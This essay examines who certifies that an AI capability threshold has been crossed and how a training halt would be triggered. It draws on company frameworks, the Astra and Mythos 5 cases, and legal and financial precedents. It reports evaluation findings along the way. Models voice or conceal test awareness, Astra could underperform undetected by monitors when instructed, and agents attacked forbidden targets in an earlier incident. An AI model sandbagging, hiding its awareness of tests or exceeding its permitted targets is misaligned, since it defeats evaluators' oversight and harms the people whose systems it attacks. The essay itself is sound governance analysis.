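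Awareness of being tested doesn't always change behaviour. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found no consistent link within single environments between deception and how often GPT-5, an older model, voiced awareness. Overall, there was less deception where the model voiced awareness more often, but this came from differences between the environments.

Most of these tests concern how a model behaves, whereas a capability halt depends on what it can do. On a capability test, a model's awareness that it is being tested mainly casts doubt on low scores, since a model can hold back but, unless it cheats, can't succeed at a task beyond its ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so undetected even by monitors built to catch this. This shows that Astra can hide a skill, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. Still, a certifier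 should trust a score of 20 hours from such a model more than a score of 10 hours.

One remedy is to leave out the runs in which the model mentions the test. OpenAI tried this in its coding simulation. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol across all runs, and about 57% fewer without the runs that showed awareness, so the choice barely mattered here. But an evaluator can only leave out runs in which the model expresses its awareness. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of samples when 20% show awareness.

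A model may voice test awareness less often without being less aware. Forkast reports that Apollo found voiced awareness in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that Sol might be less aware of tests or might just show it less. If a halt's rules made a test invalid whenever voiced awareness passed 20%, a developer could make its model's tests valid again by training the model not to mention that it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, to deal with awareness that the model doesn't express.

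Without that access, an evaluator can calculate a range. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts and mentions the test in 25 of its 60 failures, its real success rate could be from 40%, if all the failures were genuine, to 65%, if those 25 were deliberate. The decision rule must specify which end of the range to use.

### Who has to prove what

The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is unclear. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours has an interval of 5 to 40, so it doesn't settle whether the model has reached 16 hours. If training may continue unless an evaluator shows that the model has reached 16 hours, it continues. If training must stop unless the developer shows that the model is below 16 hours, it stops. These are the lower-bound and upper-bound rules from the earlier table, expressed as burdens of proof.

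The same applies to Apollo's finding about Astra, although it concerned behaviour. Apollo's results proved neither that Astra was misaligned nor that it was aligned. If the release had depended on this evidence alone, the decision would have gone against whichever side had to prove its case.

80,000 Hours describes a system of safety checkpoints that puts the burden of proof on the developer, and compares it to requiring a builder to prove that a skyscraper is safe before adding more floors. One argument for this rule is that the developer knows most about the model and can pay for better tests. The rule would also give the developer a reason to want clear results, because if its model cheated enough to spoil the measurement, it would have to stop training until it fixed the problem. If the evaluator has the burden instead, the developer benefits from unclear results and can keep training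 such a model.

The objection is that developers may be unable to meet the burden even when their models are harmless. With an interval as wide as Sol's, a developer could show that a model was under 16 hours only if its point estimate was below about 4.5 hours. A rule that required such proof would in practice have a much lower threshold than its stated one. 80,000 Hours likes the logic of checkpoints but raises the related problem that today's safety tests aren't good enough to support them.

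The drafters could divide the burden. Training continues if the whole interval lies below 16 hours and stops if it all lies above. If the interval includes 16 hours, the developer pauses training for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the evaluator repairs faulty tasks and runs them again. This limits the harm from a false halt and gives the developer a reason to help with the new test. The drafters would still need a default, because the interval could easily still include 16 hours when the pause ends. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a full working week, so a month may not be enough to build and check many new long tasks.

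## Certifying that the threshold has been reached

Suppose an evaluator reports a time horizon of 20 hours for a new model, with a confidence interval that lies wholly above 16. The tasks were sound and nobody disputes the grading. Under the specimen rule training should stop, but the developer's chips will keep running until somebody turns the report into an instruction. That takes four acts:

1. The evaluator reports the score.
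2. Somebody applies the decision rule and finds that the model has reached the threshold.
3. The certifier declares this in a formal, dated statement, which gives the finding its effect.
4. Somebody with control of the chips stops the training.

People often say that a model "triggered" the halt, which treats passing the threshold and declaring it passed as one event. Separating them makes it possible to see where a halt stalled. For example, a company can know for weeks that its model has passed the threshold and not declare it.

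The certifier can affect all four acts, including those that the rule gives to someone else:

| Act | To let it go ahead, the certifier can | To hold it up, the certifier can |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Enter the report in the record | Ask for more runs, or leave the report unanswered |
| Finding | Agree that the score meets the rule | Ask for a different kind of evidence, or reclassify the model |
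| Declaration | Sign and date the statement | Postpone it, or stay silent |
| Consequence | Name every run that must stop | Set a late starting date, or exempt some runs |

A certifier can reclassify a model by accepting its score but putting it in a category that the halt doesn't cover. For example, it might rule that the 20-hour score belongs to a team of copies rather than to "a model". If the certifier can also propose amendments to the rule, it can propose redefining the category instead of reclassifying the model.

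A request for more tests is often sensible because tests can go wrong in many ways, but a series of such requests can add up to a long delay. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, three successive 30-day delays would give developers time to get from 16 hours to about 27.

### Silence, deadlines and defaults

A certifier who stays silent gives other people nothing to challenge, whereas they could check an explicit refusal against the records and dispute it. Suppose that training stops "when the certifier declares that the model has reached 16 hours". This wording sets no deadline, so a certifier who hasn't replied after six months isn't late. It also sets no default outcome for when nobody acts, so training continues. The certifier can therefore block the halt permanently by saying nothing, even though nobody voted to give it a veto.

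Anthropic's current policy contains a deadline with a similar gap. The company must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed. The 30 days run from the determination, and the policy gives no date by which Anthropic must make one. If the company took three months to make up its mind, the analysis would be due after four. Its regular Risk Reports, due every three to six months, don't fully close the gap, because they cover internal models on much the same condition. (They must at least include any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.)

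A developer can also miss a deadline with little consequence if no default takes effect when it passes. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log of policy changes that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. It judged that the risk was minimal and that the extra time had produced better tests, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Six months may well have been more sensible, but missing the deadline led to a longer one and triggered no automatic response.

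According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. If a company's duties begin only once it determines that the threshold has been reached, delaying that determination might not be a violation.

A drafter can keep the certifier from preventing a halt by staying silent with one sentence: "If the certifier has not published a reasoned rejection within 14 days of the evaluator filing a score of 16 hours or more, training stops." The certifier doesn't control when the 14 days start, because the evaluator files the score. The clause should also limit requests for more tests, perhaps to one, or the certifier will use them to delay the halt instead.

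Halting by default also has drawbacks. An overworked certifier could stop an expensive training run by failing to open an email, and a timid one could let the deadline pass to avoid putting their name to the halt. A deputy with authority to sign would solve the first problem, and a duty to publish reasons afterwards would partly solve the second. Both drawbacks seem less serious than letting one person disable the rule by doing nothing.

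Telling an outsider the score would also make it harder to stay silent, because a government that had the score would know when a declaration was overdue. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, want developers to rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. They describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so they aren't proposing a halt.

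### Who signs at the AI companies

At Anthropic, the answer depends on the decision:

| Decision | Who makes it | Role of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of it afterwards |
| Approving a report that relies heavily on "marginal risk" | The same two, with the board and the trust | Both bodies must approve |
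| Deciding how a new model changes the latest report | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff give feedback beforehand |
| Changing the policy | The board | The chief executive and the officer propose the change, and the board consults the trust |

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, can veto the two executives' decision only when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role. Such an argument is the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models create anyway.

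Outsiders can object to a decision but can't block it. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust can also request one. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, but the policy doesn't require it to wait for their agreement. Each year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't review "substantive outcomes". At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously.

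The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on what the policy means, rules on new models and helps propose the next version of the policy. The designers of a halt might give these roles to different people.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* assigns a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, to oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

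The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for committees, not a named officer, to approve the response when a model reached an early-warning threshold. It gave the company's AGI Safety Council only as an example of these "appropriate corporate governance bodies", so it was unclear which committee would make the final decision. This vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' frameworks and found it unclear who has final decision or veto rights, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail.

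### Astra: 25 days from doubt to declaration

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company "cannot rule out" that level, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

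Under the framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI acted before it had proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. Part of the fourth act therefore came before the third. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

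OpenAI declared that the threshold had been reached on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

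This is strong evidence, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it met the definition. OpenAI describes attacks on a few systems and doesn't specify how many count as "many". It also says Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention". OpenAI used its discretion to put its own model in the stricter category, but a developer trying to avoid that category could have cited the same words to ask for more tests.

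After such a declaration, the framework requires safeguards rather than a halt. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as at release, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass the cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the accompanying restrictions on access. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the declaration.

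If a halt had taken effect at the Critical level, it would have mattered a good deal which act triggered it. OpenAI had held back a large training run for future versions of Astra and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place. A halt triggered by "cannot rule out" would have covered that run from 7 August, while one triggered by the formal declaration would have stopped it four days after it restarted.

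Public criticism has centred on the release rather than the classification. 80,000 Hours, for example, questioned whether the safeguards were sufficient. A self-executing halt would not have depended on that. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement who at OpenAI made either judgment, since the company introduces both with "we believe". A halt would need a named certifier and a signed statement.

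### Mythos 5 and a threshold not crossed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, reports the opposite finding on a different danger. The two products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but found that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for helping to develop novel chemical and biological weapons.

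A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to such weapons. A well-funded team using the model would have to be able to do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, without the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biologist was a specialist in plant disease on three teams and a generalist on the other three. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

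Anthropic gave several reasons for finding that Mythos 5 fell short. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It went along with plans even when it had noticed their flaws. In another trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and scrutiny found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic also argued that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. It called the finding "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models and accepted that Mythos 5 might now replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

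In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi thinks the model has probably crossed "the real CB-2", meaning the danger that motivates the policy rather than its technical definition. He points to the generalists' success and the time saved. The exercise is suggestive but small. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two of six places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the time saved is based on the graders' estimates. But even if Mythos 5 only brought the generalists level with specialists, it was doing some of what CB-2 describes.

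Anthropic had adopted this definition two weeks earlier, on 26 May. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with the ability to substitute for scarce experts, and lowered the level of harm to comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

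The system card's phrase about uplifting well-resourced actors is very close to the old threshold's test of help. Mythos 5 might still not have crossed that threshold, which also required a worse catastrophe. Anthropic was very probably already testing the model when it changed the wording, though that doesn't show it made the change to get a particular answer. But a certifier's ruling is hard to trust if the company can redefine the threshold shortly beforehand. A halt should apply the threshold wording and the version of the test suite in force when testing began.

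The burden of proof mattered too. For CB-1, the lower threshold for known weapons, Anthropic treats a model as having crossed unless compelling evidence shows it hasn't. If it had applied the same presumption to CB-2, it would probably have ruled, given this much uncertainty, that the model had crossed that threshold. In September Anthropic found that a successor, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

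The finding changed little in practice, because Anthropic's plan for models past CB-2 was to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biological work, and it gave Fable 5 new filters for frontier biology anyway. Its stricter recommendation to the whole industry is that a developer should be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers won't get dangerous help from the model, including by stealing it. Anthropic admits that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. If it had declared CB-2 crossed, it would probably have had to report that it fell short of its own recommendation. Under a self-executing halt, the same close judgment would have decided whether work on the model stopped.

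### Checking the test or reopening the question

The best argument for having a certifier is that tests sometimes give wrong results. OpenAI's doubts about ExploitBench show the value of a person who can ask whether a model with a perfect score had already seen the answers. A rule that triggered a halt on the score alone would stop a company's work even when the score came from a leaked answer or a bug.

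The objection is that a certifier who may reject a score for any good reason is deciding whether to halt, which the rule was meant to settle in advance. One of Anthropic's reasons, that five teams failed to produce a workable plan, is relevant to CB-2. But another, that AI does worse in real work than on tests, applies to every model and every test. A certifier who could reject a time horizon on that ground could reject any score, so no score would require a halt.

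The value of the check also depends on how often tests are wrong. Suppose that 100 models score above the threshold and that 10 of the scores are faulty. A certifier who rejects 80% of faulty scores, but also 10% of sound ones, prevents 8 false halts and causes 9 missed ones. This does more harm than good if a missed halt is the worse mistake. If 40 of the scores were faulty, the same certifier would prevent 32 false halts and cause 6 missed ones. A certifier who reviews only scores above the threshold can only reduce the number of halts, so scores just below the threshold need the same scrutiny.

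These considerations favour a certifier with a narrow job. The rule would list the defects that justify rejecting a score, such as leaked tasks, a scoring error or the wrong checkpoint. To reject a score, the certifier would have to name one of these defects and publish the evidence before the deadline. Otherwise, training would stop. Some bad scores will involve defects that nobody listed, and the developer will then have to stop training until the governing body amends the rule.

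A certifier can be confined in this way only if the trigger is a score. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 are defined in words, so whoever applies them has to weigh all the evidence to reach any finding.

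## Who certified earlier automatic rules

In 1985 the United States Congress passed a law requiring automatic spending cuts if the projected deficit exceeded a set limit. Within seven months the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had given the job of certifying the cuts to the wrong official. Traders in credit derivatives and users of a betting site have since had similar disputes over contracts that were supposed to pay out automatically.

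### Automatic budget cuts

The law, known as the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act after its three sponsors, set a maximum federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, when the maximum would reach zero. If the expected deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, across-the-board spending cuts would follow, half of them in defence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) describes the procedure:

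1. The President's budget office and Congress's budget office each estimated the coming year's deficit and the cuts needed in each programme.
2. Their directors sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, who headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), the federal auditor.
3. The Comptroller General reviewed it and reported his own conclusions to the President.
4. The President had to order the cuts in the Comptroller General's report, without changing any figure.
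5. Congress had a short period to find other savings. If it didn't, the cuts took effect.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, sued within hours of its signing. The Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, defended the law along with the Senate and the Speaker of the House. They argued that his duties were "essentially ministerial and mechanical", like a clerk's.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for five of the nine justices, disagreed. The Comptroller General had to judge facts that affected how the law applied and interpret the law to decide which calculations it required. He owed the two offices' figures "due regard" but could depart from them if he explained why. The President then had to carry out his conclusions exactly. The majority considered this executing the law. The estimates also involved judgment, because the deficit for a year that hasn't started depends on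 the economy. A forecaster who expects faster growth will usually expect more tax revenue and a smaller deficit.

Once the Court had decided that the job was executive, it mattered who could dismiss the person doing it. The President appoints the Comptroller General, but a 1921 law let Congress remove him by joint resolution for "inefficiency", "neglect of duty" and a few other causes. The majority thought these causes broad enough to cover many kinds of disagreement with Congress. It adopted a lower court's argument that officers obey whoever can remove them rather than whoever appointed them. Since Congress may not execute the laws itself, it could not give the task to someone under its control. Congress had never used the power, but the majority thought that its existence gave a Comptroller General who wanted to keep his job a reason to please Congress. Two more justices agreed with the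 result for other reasons.

Justice White dissented. He accepted that the Comptroller General would be interpreting the law, but thought Congress had written criteria precise enough to leave him little choice of policy, so it was sensible to give the calculations to someone independent of the President. White considered Congress's power to remove the Comptroller General trivial, since using it required a stated cause, a hearing, and either the President's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Nobody had threatened to remove any of the six people who had held the office since 1921.

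Justice Blackmun, also dissenting, objected to the remedy. If the two laws were incompatible, he would have blocked the unused 1921 removal power and kept the automatic cuts. He complained that the outcome under the lower court's approach depended on who sued first.

Burger and White therefore agreed that even a numerical trigger left the certifier with a law to interpret. They disagreed about how to judge the certifier's independence, with White relying on the office's record and Burger on who had the power to dismiss the officer. Burger's approach seems safer for a halt. No earlier Comptroller General had been able to dictate cuts across the whole budget, so a good record in the old job was weak evidence of how one would cope with pressure in the new one. A company employee who has certified routine safety reports for years would be in a similar position when a halt could cost the employer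 billions.

Congress had expected a legal challenge and included a fallback in the law. The two offices' report would go to a joint committee, which had five days to turn it into a resolution. Both houses would then vote on the resolution without amendments, and the President would have to sign it, so the cuts would no longer be automatic. In July 1986, Congress voted to reaffirm about $11.7 billion of cuts that the President had already ordered. That month, GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) noted that Congress was considering several ways to replace the automatic procedure.

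In 1987 Congress gave the final determination to the director of the President's budget office, whom the President can dismiss at will. The director had to consider the congressional office's figures and explain any differences, but didn't have to adopt them. This solved the constitutional problem, but it gave the certifier's job to the office that the House had distrusted in 1985. According to the lower court, the House had wanted the Comptroller General involved to protect against that office's bias towards the President.

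The 1987 law also relaxed the targets, raising the maximum deficit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and moving the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The maximum for 1990 was $100 billion, but the actual deficit was about $221 billion. A recession and the rescue of failed savings institutions explain part of the gap, so it doesn't prove that the forecasters were biased. But the trigger depended on a forecast, and the law didn't require further cuts when the forecast turned out to be wrong. In 1990, Congress replaced the fixed deficit targets with limits on spending.

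The constitutional ruling has little bearing on a private company, which may let its board dismiss whomever it likes. The effect of a mistake also differs. Once the deficit passed the margin, the size of the cuts depended on the excess, so an estimate that was $1 billion too high would lead to roughly $1 billion of unnecessary cuts. A halt is all or nothing, so under the specimen rule an error of a few minutes could stop a whole training run. The certifier would therefore face the most pressure when the score was closest to 16 hours.

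### Banks that rule on their own contracts

A credit default swap works rather like insurance on a loan. The seller pays the buyer if a particular company or government suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or certain changes to the terms of its debt. Until 2009, each buyer had to send the seller formal notices, and the two could disagree about whether the event had happened. Many firms had bought protection from one party and sold it to another, so one dispute could hold up a chain of payments.

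Since then, five regional Determinations Committees have ruled for the whole market. ISDA's *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an outside review by the law firm Linklaters, covers their work. ISDA is the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body that drew up the LIBOR terms. Anyone with a relevant contract can ask a committee whether a credit event has occurred and supply public information about it. The members establish the facts, interpret the standard definitions and vote, so the same committee both finds that the trigger is met and declares it.

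The rules provide for ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five other firms, such as investment funds, but fewer now want to serve. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists eight dealers, including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, and three other firms: Citadel, Elliott and Pimco. One of the dealers, Mizuho, does not sit on the committee for Australia and New Zealand.

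A ruling that a credit event has occurred requires 80% of the votes. ISDA (2012) presented this high threshold as a safeguard against either the buyers or the sellers of protection. As committees shrink, though, fewer firms can prevent a ruling:

| Voting members | Votes needed | Opposing votes that prevent a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (full committee) | 12 | 4 |
| 11 (four regions in 2026) | 9 | 3 |
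| 10 (Australia and New Zealand in 2026) | 8 | 3 |

If neither side gets 80%, three independent experts hear arguments from both sides and make a binding decision. This had happened four times by April 2024. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes one example, in which the members could not agree whether Novo Banco, a Portuguese bank, had undergone a government intervention that counted as a credit event.

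The committees are fairly quick. Over the five years before the review, they answered about 57% of 142 questions within 30 days, although a few took months.

Their best-known rulings came in March 2012, when the committee for Europe gave opposite answers about Greece eight days apart. Greece was about to exchange its privately held bonds for new ones with less than half the face value. On 1 March the members ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred. The Greek parliament had already passed a law that would let a large majority of bondholders bind the rest, but Greece hadn't used it yet. On 9 March Greece used the law, and the committee ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred. An auction then valued the bonds at 21.5% of their face value, so sellers of protection had to pay the other 78.5%, or about $2.5 billion in total.

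After the first ruling, critics asked what the protection was worth if such large losses didn't trigger a payment, and whether the banks on the committee were acting in their own interest. The wording of the definition suggests a more innocent explanation, because it required new terms that bound all the bondholders, and Greece imposed those only on 9 March. Still, the firms that made the ruling had money at stake in it, so outsiders had to trust that they had acted in good faith.

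Members rule on contracts to which they are parties. Dan Awrey, a legal scholar quoted in the ISDA review, calls this a potentially fatal flaw. He warns that dealers might "vote their book", meaning vote for whichever answer makes them money. They could also trade favours from one case to the next.

Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* (2025) records that the committees added a requirement for written conflict-of-interest policies in January 2016. The people who attend meetings are now always lawyers. But the rules that Linklaters reviewed in 2024 allowed those lawyers to know how much their firm stood to gain or lose, and did not stop traders from lobbying them. Many firms had stricter policies, but nobody outside each firm routinely checked whether it followed them. A member with a conflict of interest could not withdraw from a binding vote unless the question concerned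 that member or a related company.

Linklaters found broad agreement that the committees generally reach the right result, though nine of the firms and bodies it consulted were committee members. It still considered conflicts of interest the greatest risk to the system. One regulator pointed out that the banks that submitted LIBOR rates also had conflict-of-interest policies, which did not prevent manipulation.

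Some people also told the reviewers that members are reluctant to cast a minority vote because earlier dissenters were accused of voting for their own gain. A unanimous ruling is therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than it appears. A panel of certifiers for a self-executing halt could have the same problem, especially if members expected to work in the industry later.

The review suggested adding as many as three independent members, perhaps with a retired judge as chair, and letting a simple majority send hard questions to an independent panel. It also proposed keeping voters from knowing their firm's overall position. The regulators Linklaters interviewed preferred an independent panel for nearly all questions about credit events, but Linklaters wanted to give the panel a smaller role first and see how it worked.

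In July 2025 the committees gave up the general power to amend their own rules. ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), explains in *Strengthening DC Governance* that a new governance committee of 18 firms now holds that power and may not take part in any ruling. O'Malia adds that the market must have at least 30 days to comment on a proposed change. The law firm Ashurst says the governance committee's representatives must disclose conflicts of interest and step aside where appropriate.

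Because of this separation, a committee could no longer adjust a rule in the middle of a case, which Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *GC Meeting February 2026 Minutes* (2026) describes as a "gap". A March draft, Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), would let committees do so again for a "limited matter", which includes any matter arising from the case whose resolution would be "in the general interest of the market". The committee itself would decide, by an 80% vote, whether its amendment met that description. Firms with money at stake could then change the procedure for a live case and also rule that they had the power to do so. The draft would require a week of public comment in most cases, but that is only a modest safeguard.

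Under the same draft, a committee would have to consider certain questions about widely traded borrowers even if no member wanted to. Other questions would lapse unless a member agreed within two business days to take them up. Committees would also try to publish fuller reasons, but could include dissenting views only if all the voting members agreed. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *GC Meeting April 2026 Minutes* (2026) records that the governance committee voted to release the draft changes for public consultation.

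People who aren't on a committee can influence the payout by choosing when to ask for a ruling. In 2025 Ardagh, a packaging company, planned to exchange its debt for new debt and shares. According to Mondaq's *Restructuring Credit Event After Ardagh*, buyers of protection asked the committee to rule almost two months before the exchange could take effect. The payout depends on the value of the cheapest eligible debt, and Ardagh's cheapest bonds were about to become shares. A halt rule could create the same opportunity if it let a developer choose when to file its model's score.

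Credit default swaps have some protections that a halt would lack. As with LIBOR contracts, a mistake in either direction hurts a firm that can complain, while many of the people at risk from a missed halt would have no say. The committees must also rely on publishable information, such as court filings, whereas capability tests depend on private tasks and unreleased models. A mistaken ruling gives money to the wrong firm, which is serious but much easier to put right than a catastrophe.

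### Bets settled by software

A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no bank or official has to make the payment. But the program has no access to events outside the ledger, so a service called an oracle has to report them.

Polymarket, a betting site, uses an oracle called UMA. In 2025 it took bets on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. He had mostly worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion, but in late June he wore a black jacket and collared shirt to a NATO summit. Trading volume had passed $58 million while the answer was still in dispute, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*. Volume counts every trade, including resales, so it overstates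 how much bettors stood to win or lose.

Under UMA's procedure, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and others can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and those with more tokens have more votes. DL News explains that the votes stay secret until the poll closes, and that those who voted with the minority then pay a penalty.

Polymarket's Zelenskyy suit market first settled on "Yes" on 1 July, then on "No" after a challenge and a token vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that each answer drew claims of manipulation. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* contrasted the token holders' view with coverage by the BBC, Reuters and the New York Post. Critics pointed out that large token holders could secretly work with bettors, or be bettors themselves.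 UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News he had seen no evidence of collusion.

The voting rules could produce a doubtful result even if everyone was honest. Suppose a voter is sure that Zelensky wore a suit but thinks there is a 70% chance that most votes will go to "No". Voting "Yes" carries a 70% risk of a penalty, and voting "No" only a 30% risk. The penalty encourages voters to predict how others will vote. The truth is usually the best prediction when the facts are plain, but when a word is as vague as "suit", the best guide may be an earlier result, and in May UMA's voters had ruled that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. This is close to what Hart called scorer's discretion, because the voters' rewards depend on their agreement with each other and not on the rule.

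The penalty also can't deter a voter with a large enough bet. Someone who would lose $1,000 for voting with the minority, but win $1 million if the answer is "No", still has a financial incentive to vote "No". A certifier of a halt who held shares in the developer, or in its closest rival, would have a similar incentive. Secret ballots make the problem harder to detect, because nobody can compare the votes with the voters' bets until afterwards, and the token owners may be anonymous even then.

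Polymarket had already promised better safeguards in March 2025, after a bet on a minerals deal settled early and wrongly. In August, UMA began allowing only approved users to propose answers for Polymarket. This should reduce careless proposals, but token holders still decide disputed cases, so it did not address the complaint that large holders may also be betting.

The comparison with a halt is weakest on the trigger. People already disagreed about what counts as a suit, and no measurement could have settled it, whereas an evaluator can repeat a capability test and publish how it calculated the score. Bettors can also stay away from a badly worded question.

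Software could still help with the last step of a halt. A program that cut off a developer's chips as soon as someone filed a score of 16 hours would prevent the developer from delaying the shutdown. But it would act just as quickly on a wrong score, so the developer could reasonably demand time to challenge the score before the program acted. Someone would then have to judge the challenge.

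## Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold in 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had written the definition, collected the data and then decided whether the threshold had been met. Like a bank on a Determinations Committee, it had money at stake in the decision. METR, which had seen much of the same data, thought Anthropic might have passed the threshold almost four months earlier.

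### What counts as a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which was the subject of the dispute in 2026, is a doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. Under the policy, this means that a single year brings the progress "one would see in two years at baseline". Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must be likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

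Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year before AI did much of the research, and by 20 in the past year. Somebody still has to settle several questions about this apparent doubling of the annual gain.

The policy compares the current pace of progress with both the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI and the pace it would expect now without that help. If new staff and better data would have raised the pace to 13 points anyway, a current pace of 20 points is only about 1.5 times as fast. Nobody can observe the 13-point pace, because it belongs to a hypothetical Anthropic that never used AI for research.

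Anthropic measures progress with AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. A different mix of tests could give a different ratio.

The policy puts no figure on "substantial part." It also warns that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity, and the two can be far apart. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. Suppose they are right, and that human work takes up 55% of a research project while waiting for chips to finish experiments takes the other 45%. Doing the human part 12 times as fast would shorten the project to 45% + 55%/12, or about half its former length, so progress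 would only double.

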